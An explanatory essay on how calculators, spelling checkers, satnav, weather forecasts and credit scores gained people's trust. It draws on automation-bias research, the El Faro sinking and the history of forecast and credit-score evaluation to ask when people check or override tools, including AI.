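# How calculators, spell-checkers, satnav, weather forecasts and credit scores came to be trusted, and what this predicts about overriding AI

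## Deference, reliance and the five tools

Calculators, spelling and grammar checkers, satellite navigation, weather forecasts and credit scores were all doubted when they were new, but most people now routinely follow them without checking. AI systems that write, advise and recommend decisions may come to be trusted in the same way. Whether they do, and whether people will still overrule them when they are wrong, depends on three things that are easily confused: how reliable a tool is, how much people rely on it, and whether they could have noticed its errors.

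The last voyage of the US cargo ship El Faro included both a good and a bad use of a weather forecast. In autumn 2015 the ship left Jacksonville, Florida, while a storm named Joaquin was gathering in the Atlantic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, later judged that departure reasonable. Weener (2018) told a committee of the House of Representatives that the captain still had several ways to avoid the storm. Early on 30 September the captain and the chief mate checked the storm's track in a forecasting program called Bon Voyage System and turned the ship slightly south to gain distance. Their decision was sensible given the forecast, even though the forecast turned out to be wrong and Joaquin moved further south than predicted.

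The captain relied too heavily on the program. The ship also received text bulletins from the National Hurricane Center, which arrived on the bridge by satellite. The program's files went to the captain's e-mail, and their storm data typically ran six hours behind other sources, plus however long he took to download them. The NTSB found that he still favoured the program throughout the voyage. According to CBS News, he dismissed several requests from his mates for a slower, safer route, and investigators concluded from the voyage recorder that he did not know about the delay. The ship sank on 1 October with all 33 people on board. The stale data was one cause among several. The board also blamed a weak safety culture at the company and outdated open lifeboats, CBS News reported.

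### The terms

Reliance means acting on a tool's output, whether or not anyone has checked it. Deference is narrower and means acting on the output without checking it, or despite having evidence against it. An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and it can prevent a mistake or cause one. The captain relied on a forecast when he turned south, and he deferred to one when he stuck with the program's picture of the storm despite newer bulletins and his mates' advice.

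*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people come to depend on machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not rely on it, for instance because there is no time to switch it on. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Here it means the match between how much people rely on a tool and how often it is right. People can rely on a tool too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours before running aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

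Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific to one function of a machine, which fits El Faro closely. FreightWaves' *Storm data supplied to El Faro was 10 hours out of date* reported that an executive of the supplier told investigators the program's underlying model data was up to date. The problem was in the hurricane data. A captain with well-calibrated trust would have used the program for waves and wind in the open ocean and looked elsewhere for the storm's position.

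Automation bias is relying on a tool's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow a tool's wrong advice, and to omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. A driver makes a commission error by turning onto a closed road because it is on the satnav route. A writer makes an omission error by posting a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it.

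Both effects can be large. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students handled 100 events in a simulated cockpit. Half of them had an aid that prompted them when something needed doing. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 among students working without it. On six others it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of those on average. Yet the group with the aid still got more events right overall, about 89 of 100 against 84. These students deferred to the aid even though they underrated it in general, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

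Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person; algorithm appreciation means giving it more. The first term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, who found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured something slightly different, the weight that people put on advice:

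weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice runs from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it outright. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. They moved 45% of the way to the advice when told it came from an algorithm and 30% when told it came from other people. The stranger weighed 164 pounds, so even those who thought the advice came from an algorithm relied on it too little. Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than human advice, which need not amount to over-reliance.

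The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the algorithm at work chose it more often than they chose a human. Aversion appeared after people saw the algorithm make errors. If that holds outside the laboratory, people should show little aversion to a tool whose errors they don't see.

### What the tools compute

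A calculator carries out the calculation its user keys in. Its arithmetic is practically always right within the limits of its display, so nearly every wrong answer comes from making an entry error or choosing the wrong calculation.

A spelling checker compares each typed word with a stored list, marks words that are not on it, and suggests listed words with similar spellings. A grammar checker tests whole sentences against rules or against patterns drawn from large collections of text, but neither tool has access to what the writer meant.

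Satnav here means any device or phone app that gives a driver turn-by-turn directions. The receiver works out its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. The software then searches a digital road map for the route with the shortest estimated travel time, often using live traffic reports. The route can be no better than the map's record of which roads exist, which are open and how fast a car can travel on them.

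Weather forecasts start from measurements by satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. A computer uses these to estimate the current state of the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid, then applies the physics of air, heat and moisture to calculate how that state will change. Professional forecasters receive the result, called guidance, and may change it before the public sees it.

A credit score is a weighted sum of facts about a loan applicant. Rona-Tas describes the method in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*. Statisticians use the records of past borrowers to find the weights that best separate those who repaid from those who defaulted. The lender then applies those weights to the same facts about a new applicant and accepts anyone above a cut-off. The best-known American score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850.

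### How errors come to light

Feedback means learning afterwards whether the tool was right, and the five tools differ in it more than in almost anything else.

| Tool | Who uses it | Who may override it | Typical error | When the user learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Pupils, shoppers, clerks, nurses | The user | Right answer to the wrong sum | At once if the size looks absurd; otherwise when a bill or dose goes wrong, or never |
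| Spelling and grammar checker | Anyone who types | The writer | No mark on a real word in the wrong place; a mark on correct text | When a reader points it out; often never |
| Satnav | Drivers | The driver | Route along a closed, unsuitable or slow road | Within minutes if the road is closed; often never if it is only slow |
| Weather forecast | The public, farmers, ships' crews, professional forecasters | The forecaster before issue; afterwards anyone who plans differently | Rain or storm in the wrong place or at the wrong hour | Usually the next day |
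| Credit score | Lenders | A loan officer, where the lender allows it | High score for someone who defaults; low score for someone who would have repaid | Months or years after a loan; never after a rejection |

A calculator error can get past several people. ISMP Canada's *Safe Medication Practices* analysed the death of a cancer patient who received 5,250 mg of fluorouracil over four hours instead of the prescribed four days. A nurse working out the pump rate on a calculator left out a division by 24, so she entered 28.8 millilitres an hour, the volume for a whole day, instead of 1.2. A colleague she asked to check the figure worked it out in her head and on scrap paper and missed the mistake. ISMP Canada also noted that the pharmacy label could have seemed to confirm the wrong rate.

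Drivers notice immediately when satnav sends them down a road that ends in a field, but they get no feedback when it picks a route ten minutes slower than the alternative, because they did not drive the alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with a driver whose traffic-sensitive GPS picks the wrong way to work. The driver finds out only because a co-worker mentions that traffic on the usual road was not so bad.

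The lender's position is worse, and waiting does not improve it. Rona-Tas points out that a lender needs to know how likely applicants are to repay, but can only find out how likely people are to repay once it has granted them a loan. Scoring models typically sort 60 to 80 per cent of cases correctly, but that figure comes from people who got loans. A lender could in principle accept everyone for a while and see who repays, but that would be expensive. It would also attract applicants who had heard that nobody was screening them, so the results would not apply once screening resumed.

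### When checking pays

Whether to check a tool is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the output contains an error, d the chance that a check would find it, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of checking. Without a check the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user pays c and still bears the errors that the check misses, p × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule: check if p × d × L exceeds c. (If correcting an error also costs something, take that off L.)

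All the figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Case | p | d | L | c | p × d × L | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed note to a colleague | 0.20 | 0.70 | £1 | £1 | £0.14 | No |
| Typed letter to a client | 0.20 | 0.70 | £10 | £1 | £1.40 | Yes |
| Same letter, writer's spelling has slipped | 0.20 | 0.40 | £10 | £1 | £0.80 | No |
| Satnav on the usual drive to work | 0.02 | 0.80 | £3 | £2 | £0.05 | No |
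| Satnav on an unpaved mountain road | 0.02 | 0.80 | £5,000 | £2 | £80.00 | Yes |

The two satnav rows have the same reliability and differ only in the loss, though on a real mountain track p is probably higher too. Suppose a driver makes 300 trips a year, of which 299 are ordinary and one crosses the mountain. Checking every route costs £600 and prevents expected losses of about £94, so never checking is better than always checking by about £506 a year. Checking only the mountain route is better still, beating never checking by £78, but the driver has to recognise the one trip in 300 that is different, and the screen may look the same as on the other 299. Drivers who followed satnav into danger had often been relying on a habit that had served them well.

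Falling skill lowers d, the chance that a person catches an error when checking. When the writer's d drops from 0.70 to 0.40, rereading the client letter is no longer worth the £1 of time it takes. Giving up the reread is then the correct response, even though the expected cost of each letter rises from £1.60 to £2.00. If people also lose a skill by leaving it to a tool, which is what deskilling means, then less checking brings less practice and d falls further. High stakes keep checking worthwhile even when skill is much weaker. On the mountain road, d would have to fall to 0.02 before checking stopped being worth the time.

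Formal models of checking AI output lead to the same rule. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, models checking as a search for defects. In his worked case, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, while a missed one wastes 600 minutes. The first minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding a defect if there is one, and finding it saves 590 minutes, so checking is worthwhile once the error rate passes roughly 0.85%. If defects were four times as hard to find, the threshold would rise to about 3.4%. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar condition for chains of AI programs, where checking a program's input can catch inherited errors but not mistakes made afterwards. A more thorough check is worthwhile only if it catches enough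 additional inherited errors to justify the extra resources it uses.

The rule leaves out a third choice, doing without the tool. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using under full review only where checking takes much less work than doing the task. Redoing a long division by hand to check a calculator saves no work. Roughly estimating the size of the answer is much quicker, but gives a lower d.

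People do seem to check more when checking is easier or a right answer is worth more to them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when correct answers earned higher pay or when the explanations were easier to check. These results show only the direction of the effect and don't establish that people check the right amount. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen, though a demanding tracking task was competing for their attention.

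A person can also apply the rule correctly but with the wrong p. On El Faro, the newer bulletins were already on the bridge, so c was close to zero, and L was the ship and everyone aboard. The captain apparently didn't suspect that the file was old. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes once the later damage is counted, provided the true rate is well above the threshold. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses about seven minutes. Learning the true rate is also slow. To be 95% confident that it is below Lijo's 0.85% threshold, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

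L also does not always fall on the person who decides whether to check. A lender that turns down a good applicant loses the profit on one loan and never learns of the mistake. The applicant misses out on the house or car and cannot override the score.

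## Historical records: how calculators, spell-checkers and satnav became ordinary

Opponents of the classroom calculator feared that pupils who relied on it would never learn enough arithmetic to catch a keying error or manage without a machine. They seldom said that it got sums wrong, whereas critics of spelling checkers and satnav complained more about the tools' own mistakes. All three still spread in much the same way, as people bought them or found them already installed on a computer or phone, and teachers, examiners and governments worked out rules afterwards.

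### Calculators: twenty years of argument in schools

The first pocket calculators went on sale in Japan in 1970 and cost hundreds of dollars. By 1976 some models sold for as little as $8, as the historian Bronwen Everill recounts in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* (2025). That year, a school administrator in Princeton warned that schools might avoid the question of calculators even though pupils had them anyway. Hack Education (2015), a website on the history of classroom technology, cites a magazine's claim that there was one calculator for every nine Americans in 1975.

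In October 1974 the editors of *The Mathematics Teacher*, a journal for American maths teachers, put seven propositions to a sample of teachers, mathematicians and laymen. *Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974) reports that 96% agreed that calculators would allow more realistic problems and so motivate students, but 72% opposed giving every seventh-grader, aged about 12, one for personal use. Some opponents objected to the cost, and others wanted to wait only a year or two. Respondents also feared that students would use the machine as a crutch and become mentally lazy, a fear that outlasted the 1970s. A few mentioned errors. One said that people always need to check mechanical devices, and another that someone who could not do arithmetic would be lost when the machine was missing or faulty. The editors gave no sample size and called the sample preliminary, so the percentages are only a rough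 guide to opinion.

The board of the journal's publisher, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), had already recommended the calculator as a classroom aid in September 1974. A year later it approved nine uses, which Delta-K's *Minicalculators in our Schools 1975* (1976) lists. One was as an "answer key" against which pupils could check their pencil work. Even at the start of the dispute, then, the calculator's supporters treated its arithmetic as the standard.

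The council stated in *A Position Statement on Calculators in the Classroom* (1979) that students with calculators would still need to learn computational skills. Its *Agenda for Action* (1980) called for calculators at all grade levels, but also for a significant part of early teaching to be done without them. Readers surveyed by the Alberta teachers' journal Delta-K had disagreed about whether students who could not remember their basic skills should have a calculator (*Editor's Report on Calculator Questionnaire*, 1977).

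The best-known protest came in April 1986, outside the Washington hotel where the council was holding its annual conference, just after it had adopted a policy of building calculators into mathematics teaching at every level. *Math* (Rothman, 1986) describes a "small group" of teachers led by John Saxon, a textbook publisher from Oklahoma. One of their signs read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". Saxon told the Los Angeles Times, for its report *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, that calculators had a place in high school and perhaps in junior high, but that younger children would treat them as "a magic box" and resist the drill that gives them a feel for numbers. The two sides disagreed more about when to introduce calculators and what children should learn first than about whether to use them. Both sides also had commercial interests. Saxon sold back-to-basics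 textbooks, while Rockwell International, which made calculators, had sponsored a symposium for Chicago-area teachers in 1974 and supplied the proceedings, *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977).

Parents objected more bluntly that using a calculator was cheating. In 1986, few maths teachers in Kansas, and none in the Lawrence school district, regularly used calculators as learning tools, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* (2011). Marilyn Suydam, a researcher at Ohio State University, told the Los Angeles Times in 1987 that between 20% and 50% of elementary classes used them to some extent. She said the parents who opposed calculators often insisted that their schools buy computers.

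Officials approved calculators well before teachers used them regularly in class. In 1988 the heads of the state school systems held their longest debate of the year over the council's request that they endorse calculators in classes and exams, Mathis reported in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (1988). They backed the policy but added a proviso about computation skills. A national assessment surveyed teachers in 1990, 16 years after the council first endorsed calculators. *Calculators and Computers*, a summary from NCES, the US government's education statistics office, reports that 47% of fourth-graders and 22% of eighth-graders had never been asked to use a calculator in a maths class. Only 3% of fourth-graders and 19% of eighth-graders were allowed to use one freely.

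### How examiners settled it

Exams began to allow calculators over the next few years. The College Board, which runs the main American college-entrance tests, let students use them in its Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus exam in 1983. It withdrew permission a year later because the rule was unfair to students who did not own one, according to Hack Education. Connecticut became the first state to require calculators in a state test in 1986. New York permitted them in its Regents exams in 1991 and required them the year after. The Casualty Actuarial Society did not let trainee actuaries use calculators in its exams until 1982, although their future work consists largely of calculation, according to the society's *Significant Moments in the History of Calculators on CAS Exams*.

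The SAT, the College Board's general entrance test, mattered most because more than 1.7 million students a year took it. The trustees voted in autumn 1990 to permit calculators from spring 1994. Pitsch (1990), in *S.A.T. Revisions Will Be Included In Spring '94 Test*, reported that questions about calculators had helped to delay the vote by about a month, though a proposed essay caused more of the trouble. At the first sittings under the new rules, in 1994, 87% of students brought a calculator, and by 1997 95% did. The board also returned to AP Calculus. Morgan and Stevens (1991), in *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use*, gave trial papers to nearly 7,000 students at more than 400 schools to test the effect of calculators. From May 1995, the course treated a graphing calculator as an integral part of the subject.

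By 1982 Suydam had reviewed 75 studies and concluded that pupils taught with calculators did as well in tests as other pupils, or better. Five years later calculators were still scarce in classrooms, which she blamed on resistance from parents and teachers. Falling prices probably did more than research to get calculators accepted. The College Board's objection in 1984 was that some students had no calculator, and that objection weakens as prices drop. Once an important exam allowed calculators, schools that kept them out of lessons put their own students at a disadvantage. Classrooms also influenced exams. Viadero noted in *Jittery Students Are Put to Test With New S.A.T* (1994) that the SAT's designers meant their changes to reflect what was already happening in classrooms.

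Everill adds a commercial reason. Texas Instruments worked with teachers on lesson materials and training, and found that teachers did not want a calculator that kept gaining new features. Its TI-84 Plus has barely changed since 2004. Everill argues that calculators were not bound to end up in classrooms, and that the TI-84 Plus has lasted because its limits suit teachers and examiners.

Calculators were routine among American adults by the mid-1980s. They became routine in schools later, roughly between the 1990 assessment and the SAT figures of 1994 to 1997. Even then, their use in schools was not "unquestioned." California barred calculators from its statewide tests in 1997. In 2005, after years of criticism, the NCTM issued a new statement stressing "balance" with paper-and-pencil work, as Cavanagh reported in *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* (2005).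 The SAT brought back a section without calculators in 2016 and dropped it only when the test went digital. Students must still complete parts of the AP calculus exams without a calculator, under the College Board's *AP Exams Calculator Policy*. These limits all concern what students should be able to do unaided, and none reflects doubt about the calculator's accuracy.

### Spelling checkers: from a command to a default

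Spelling checkers began as separate programs. Ralph Gorin wrote an influential one for a mainframe computer at Stanford University in 1971, and by the early 1980s firms were selling similar programs to owners of personal computers. Users finished a draft, saved it, started the checker, waited, and decided what to do about each word it did not recognise. Later in the decade, word processors included spelling checkers, but users still had to start them with a command.

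In 1995, Microsoft Word began checking spelling while people typed, rather than afterwards, and putting a wavy red line under any word it did not recognise. The 1997 version added green lines for grammar. Microsoft switched both on by default, so writers got the checks without having to do anything. Web browsers and phones later did the same.

Writers used to run the spell-checker only on documents that seemed worth the trouble, usually once, and they knew afterwards whether they had done it. With checking always on, the software checks every note and e-mail without the writer deciding to use it. A page without red lines looks like a page without errors, so a writer can make an omission error without ever having chosen to rely on the software. The older programs could also give a writer false confidence, but only after the writer had asked for a check.

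The new default also had a benefit. Many writers would never have run a separate program on a short note, and automatic marking catches the simple slips there with almost no effort. But it removes the moment when a writer considers how much checking a particular text deserves.

Automatic correction changes the word itself, whereas a red line only marks it, so a writer who does nothing accepts the software's change. To undo the change, the writer first has to notice it. Word could already replace some common typing errors in 1993, and the iPhone did so from its launch in 2007.

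By the early 1990s, people commonly mocked spell-checkers. In 1992 the biologist Jerrold Zar wrote a comic poem in which more than half the words are wrong but all are correctly spelled, so a checker would accept every one. Zar was right about this weakness, but the use of checkers kept spreading. The shift can only be dated roughly, from the 1980s, when using a checker was an optional step, to about 2000, when it was a normal part of typing. Sales figures can't narrow this down, because nobody bought checkers separately once they were part of the word processor.

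Writers still overrule these tools by leaving names underlined, rejecting grammar suggestions and switching the marks off. British exam boards normally require schools to disable spelling and grammar checks when a candidate types an exam, for the same reason that calculus students have to put their calculators away.

### Satnav: from an expensive extra to a free app

The earliest car navigation systems worked without satellites. They showed drivers their position on a map but left them to choose the route and decide where to turn. Honda's Electro Gyrocator of 1981 tracked the car's movement with a gyroscope and showed its position against a map printed on transparent film. The Etak Navigator, which went on sale in California in 1985, combined a compass with wheel sensors and read its maps from cassette tapes. Systems that used Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites appeared in some Japanese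 cars from 1990, as expensive extras.

The US armed forces, which run GPS, deliberately blurred the civilian signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, enough in a town to place a car in the next street. Carmakers could work around the error by adding wheel sensors and matching the car's movements to the road map, but a cheap portable receiver could not do this nearly as well. President Clinton ordered an end to the blurring on 1 May 2000. The typical error fell overnight to between 10 and 20 metres, even on receivers people already owned.

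Portable satnavs that stuck to the windscreen sold in large numbers in the mid-2000s. In October 2009 Google released free spoken turn-by-turn directions for Android phones, at first only in the United States, and Nokia made navigation free on its phones three months later. Drivers with these phones no longer had to decide whether satnav was worth buying because, like the spelling checker, it came with a machine they had bought for other reasons.

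Warnings about satnav began early, and the official ones mostly concerned distraction. The 2007 edition of the Highway Code, the British government's guide to the rules of the road, lists satellite navigation among the systems that can distract drivers. British newspapers of the mid-2000s were more interested in wrong directions and ran frequent stories about lorries stuck in village lanes. Some villages put up signs telling drivers to ignore their satnavs. In March 2012 a transport minister, Norman Baker, met mapping companies, local councils and hauliers to discuss how to get correct road information into the devices. By then the government was treating bad directions as a fault in the maps and assuming that drivers would follow their satnavs.

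The reaction to Apple's first maps app, later the same year, supports the same conclusion. Customers found towns in the wrong place and roads missing. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised and suggested that they use competitors' maps until Apple's improved. People switched to another satnav rather than going back to paper maps.

Surveys and rules are the best evidence of when satnav became ordinary. In 2015 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 67% of US smartphone owners used their phones for turn-by-turn directions while driving at least occasionally, including 31% who did so frequently. The remaining third never did. In December 2017 following a satnav became part of the British driving test for most candidates. The examiner supplies the device and sets the route, and a candidate who takes a wrong turn loses no marks if the driving is safe. Satnav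 therefore went from a curiosity to a routine tool between about 2004 and the mid-2010s, faster than the calculator spread through American schools. Warnings about its use continued. Also in 2017, the American motoring organisation AAA published tests of 30 new cars in which drivers took 40 seconds on average to enter a destination, and it advised against doing this while driving because it took so long.

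### Owning a tool and checking it

In 1994, 87% of students brought a calculator to the SAT, but some may not have used it, and the College Board has always said that every question can be solved without one. Exam rules, prices and ownership surveys show that a tool was available and acceptable, but not how often people doubted its answers.

The 1990 assessment came a little closer, because it recorded when students used the calculator, both on questions that needed one and on questions that did not. NCES counted students as good judges if they made the right choice at least 85% of the time and used the calculator on at least half of the questions that needed it. Only 57% of fourth-graders, 44% of eighth-graders and 30% of twelfth-graders met that standard. The three groups answered different questions, so the falling percentages do not prove that judgement got worse with age. The test measured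 whether students chose to use a calculator, not whether they checked the result.

Teachers knew that it mattered for children to check a calculator's answer against a rough estimate. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times visited a fourth-grade class in Santa Ana, California, where children with an imaginary $25 to spend in a restaurant used a calculator to total their bill at $24.78. A teacher then asked whether they would get back a dollar or 50 cents, so that they would learn to judge the size of an answer. Newspapers and policy statements record lessons like that one, but not whether the same children checked totals at the till as adults. A shopper who estimates the bill and finds it about right pays in the same way as one who never looked.

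## Historical records: how weather forecasts and credit scores gained authority

Drivers and shoppers mostly chose satnav and calculators for themselves, or chose the phone that came with them. But weather services and lenders made the decision to adopt computer forecasts and credit scores, often despite the doubts of experienced staff who did the same work by judgement, and everyone else had to accept the results. Forecasts then gained authority as weather services recorded their errors for decades, whereas credit scoring spread with very little direct evidence that it beat loan officers.

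### FitzRoy's storm warnings

Robert FitzRoy, who had captained HMS Beagle on Charles Darwin's voyage, became head of the British government's new meteorological department in 1854. His job was to collect records of winds and currents for sailors, not to predict the weather. In October 1859 a storm wrecked the ship Royal Charter off Anglesey, killing about 450 people. FitzRoy then won permission to warn ports by telegraph. Coastal stations wired him their readings every morning, and when he expected a gale he wired the harbours, where staff hoisted cones and drums on a mast. The warnings began in February 1861, and that August he also started sending daily forecasts to the newspapers.

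The press mocked the forecasts that were wrong, and leading scientists objected that FitzRoy relied on experience and had no proper theory of storms. After he killed himself in 1865, a committee led by the statistician Francis Galton reviewed his records. It found no good evidence for the daily forecasts. It rated the storm warnings more highly, but complained that FitzRoy had left no clear rules for making them. Both services stopped in 1866, as control of the department passed to a committee chosen by the Royal Society.

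Ports and shipowners wanted the warnings back, and got a cautious version at the end of 1867. The new telegrams reported gales that had already struck elsewhere, and captains had to draw their own conclusions. Daily public forecasts did not resume until 1879.

Sailors and scientists judged FitzRoy's warnings by different standards. A fishing crew that stays in port loses a day's catch, worth C. A crew that sails into a gale may lose the boat and their lives, worth L. Staying in port is worthwhile if the chance of a gale after a warning is greater than C ÷ L. With a catch worth £5 and the boat alone worth £200 (both figures are invented), the crew should heed the warnings even if a gale follows only one in 30 of them. The scientists wanted FitzRoy to justify his predictions, which was much harder.

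### Keeping count

An American dispute of the 1880s showed that a simple percentage of correct forecasts can be misleading. In spring 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, forecast whether a tornado would occur in each of a set of districts.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

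Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Meteorologists now allow for this by measuring skill, the improvement over a simple baseline:

skill = (correct forecasts − correct baseline forecasts) ÷ (all forecasts − correct baseline forecasts)

Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts as accurate as the baseline. Finley's skill was (2,708 − 2,752) ÷ (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. Yet people in the path of a tornado would have been better off with his forecasts, because he predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and the baseline would have predicted none.

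### Computers against forecasters

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson worked out how to calculate the weather decades before there were computers to do it. His one trial forecast, published in 1922, took weeks of arithmetic and gave a pressure rise of 145 millibars in six hours at a place where the barometer had hardly moved. In 1950 an American team tried again on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The results were promising, though a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to run. Sweden began issuing regular computer forecasts in 1954 and the United States in 1955.

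Experienced forecasters drew their charts by hand, and many did not believe that a machine solving simplified equations could match them. The early American computer forecasts were indeed worse than the hand-drawn ones, and became as good only around 1958. Britain's Met Office did not start regular computer forecasts until 1965.

From 1954, American meteorologists graded forecast charts on the S1 score, which compares the forecast pressure differences between neighbouring places with the real ones. They considered a chart that scored 70 useless. A score of 20 was practically perfect in their view, because experienced forecasters who charted the same observations differed from one another by about that much. By the 1990s, American computer forecasts of the upper air 36 hours ahead scored close to 20. Forecasts in general have gained about a day of useful range each decade since the 1980s,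 so a five-day forecast is now roughly as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. The US National Hurricane Center publishes its errors every year. By the late 2010s, the errors in its three-day forecasts of a storm's position were about a third as large as in the 1980s, though it could still miss badly, as it did with Joaquin in 2015.

Few members of the public saw these scores, so the scores cannot have persuaded many people directly. But anyone could run a rough version of the same test by comparing the evening forecast with the next day's weather. Professional forecasters did see the scores, and their doubts faded. By 1977 Leonard Snellman, a senior American forecaster, worried that his colleagues had begun to follow the computer too readily.

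### From Durand to the department stores

Credit scores met the same disbelief as weather forecasts, but people could not check them against results every day and come to trust them. In 1941 David Durand of the US National Bureau of Economic Research compared records of good and bad loans to find which facts about borrowers distinguished the two. According to Rona-Tas, banks had little interest in replacing trained loan officers with tedious calculations that most bankers could not follow. A few retailers devised their own systems. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) mentions one at the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel's in the 1950s, where teams of women worked with punch cards and 42-pound calculators.

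Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded the company now called FICO in California in 1956. In 1958 they wrote to the 50 largest American lenders to explain credit scoring, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. Poon, a sociologist who interviewed many of Fair, Isaac's former employees, reports that the firm first made American Investment two scorecards, one for the St. Louis area and one for the rest of the state. By 1960 Fair, Isaac had a system for all 800 of the lender's offices.

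Making a scorecard took a lot of manual work. Staff travelled to branch offices and photographed loan files page by page. Women working at home, for a few cents a file, turned the handwritten entries into codes. An analyst decided what counted as a bad loan, which might mean one missed payment or three months of them, and then worked out how many points each answer deserved. The lender's clerks received a printed card and added up an applicant's points by hand. Each scorecard was based on one lender's past customers, so the same person could be a good risk at one firm and a poor one at another.

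Large retail chains such as Montgomery Ward, Macy's and Bloomingdale's began using credit scoring in the 1960s, well before most banks. Rona-Tas explains that these chains already used computers for stock and billing, and that they needed quick decisions because customers at the counter would not wait days for an answer.

### Did scoring beat loan officers?

Fair, Isaac sold credit scoring mainly on its accuracy. Rona-Tas argues that lenders adopted it for other reasons, since they had very little direct evidence that it predicted better than their own staff. Chandler and Coffman, whose 1979 article later writers often cited as proof, admitted that nobody had reported a study comparing the two methods. Most of the evidence came from Fair, Isaac itself.

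In his account, lenders adopted scoring because it was cheap and fast, gave managers control and offered protection from blame. Once a lender had paid for the system, each application cost little to process. Unskilled clerks could replace loan officers, and head office could set the cut-off for every branch. A banker whose loans went bad could say that he had followed standard practice, and a lender accused of discrimination could point to a formula.

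All of this could be true whether or not scoring was accurate, and research in other fields suggests that it was probably at least as accurate as loan officers. Rona-Tas himself quotes a 1989 review in *Science* by Robyn Dawes and colleagues, who concluded from 35 years of research that statistical methods predict human behaviour at least as well as experts do, even when the experts have more information. He also cites a comparison of 136 studies that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000. Up to half of the studies favoured the statistical method, at most one in seven favoured the human judges, and the rest found the two roughly equal. Only five of the studies were about economics. The statistical method did better in four of those, though only narrowly in two.

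There are good reasons to expect such a result in lending. A formula weighs a fact the same way every time, whereas two loan officers may disagree about it. Advocates of scoring also said that loan officers were too cautious, because their bosses reviewed the bad loans they made but not the good customers they turned away. Defenders of loan officers replied that people cope better with unusual cases and changing conditions, and can give rejected applicants reasons they can act on. Few of the studies address these points in lending, so the size of any advantage scoring has over loan officers remains unknown.

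Rona-Tas also tried three standard scoring methods on the records of 1,225 British borrowers, of whom 902 had turned out good and 323 bad. His results look different beside the simplest baseline, which is to approve everyone:

| Method | Classified correctly | Bad borrowers caught | Good borrowers classed as bad | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 73.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear regression | 74.4% | 24 | 14 | 0.03 |
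| Logistic regression | 74.5% | 34 | 23 | 0.03 |
| Discriminant analysis | 63.3% | 188 | 314 | −0.39 |

The two regressions were barely more accurate than approving everyone. Discriminant analysis, the method Fair, Isaac originally used, was less accurate overall than approving everyone but caught more than half of the bad borrowers. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, its value depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A lender usually loses far more on a default than on turning away a good customer, so it would set its cutoff for rejection well below the 50% chance of default used in this test. A score may therefore rank borrowers usefully even when its percentage of correct answers looks poor.

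The lack of records on rejected applicants could also mislead lenders. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) describes a meeting in about 1970 at which a Household Finance manager said he had a feeling that black borrowers repaid less reliably than white borrowers in the same circumstances. Earl Isaac's team built scorecards from the company's files with and without race, and the two versions gave identical results. The manager's boss conceded the point. But Poon notes that if Household had been stricter with black applicants, those it accepted would have been unusually reliable, so the test could not show how reliably the rejected applicants would have repaid.

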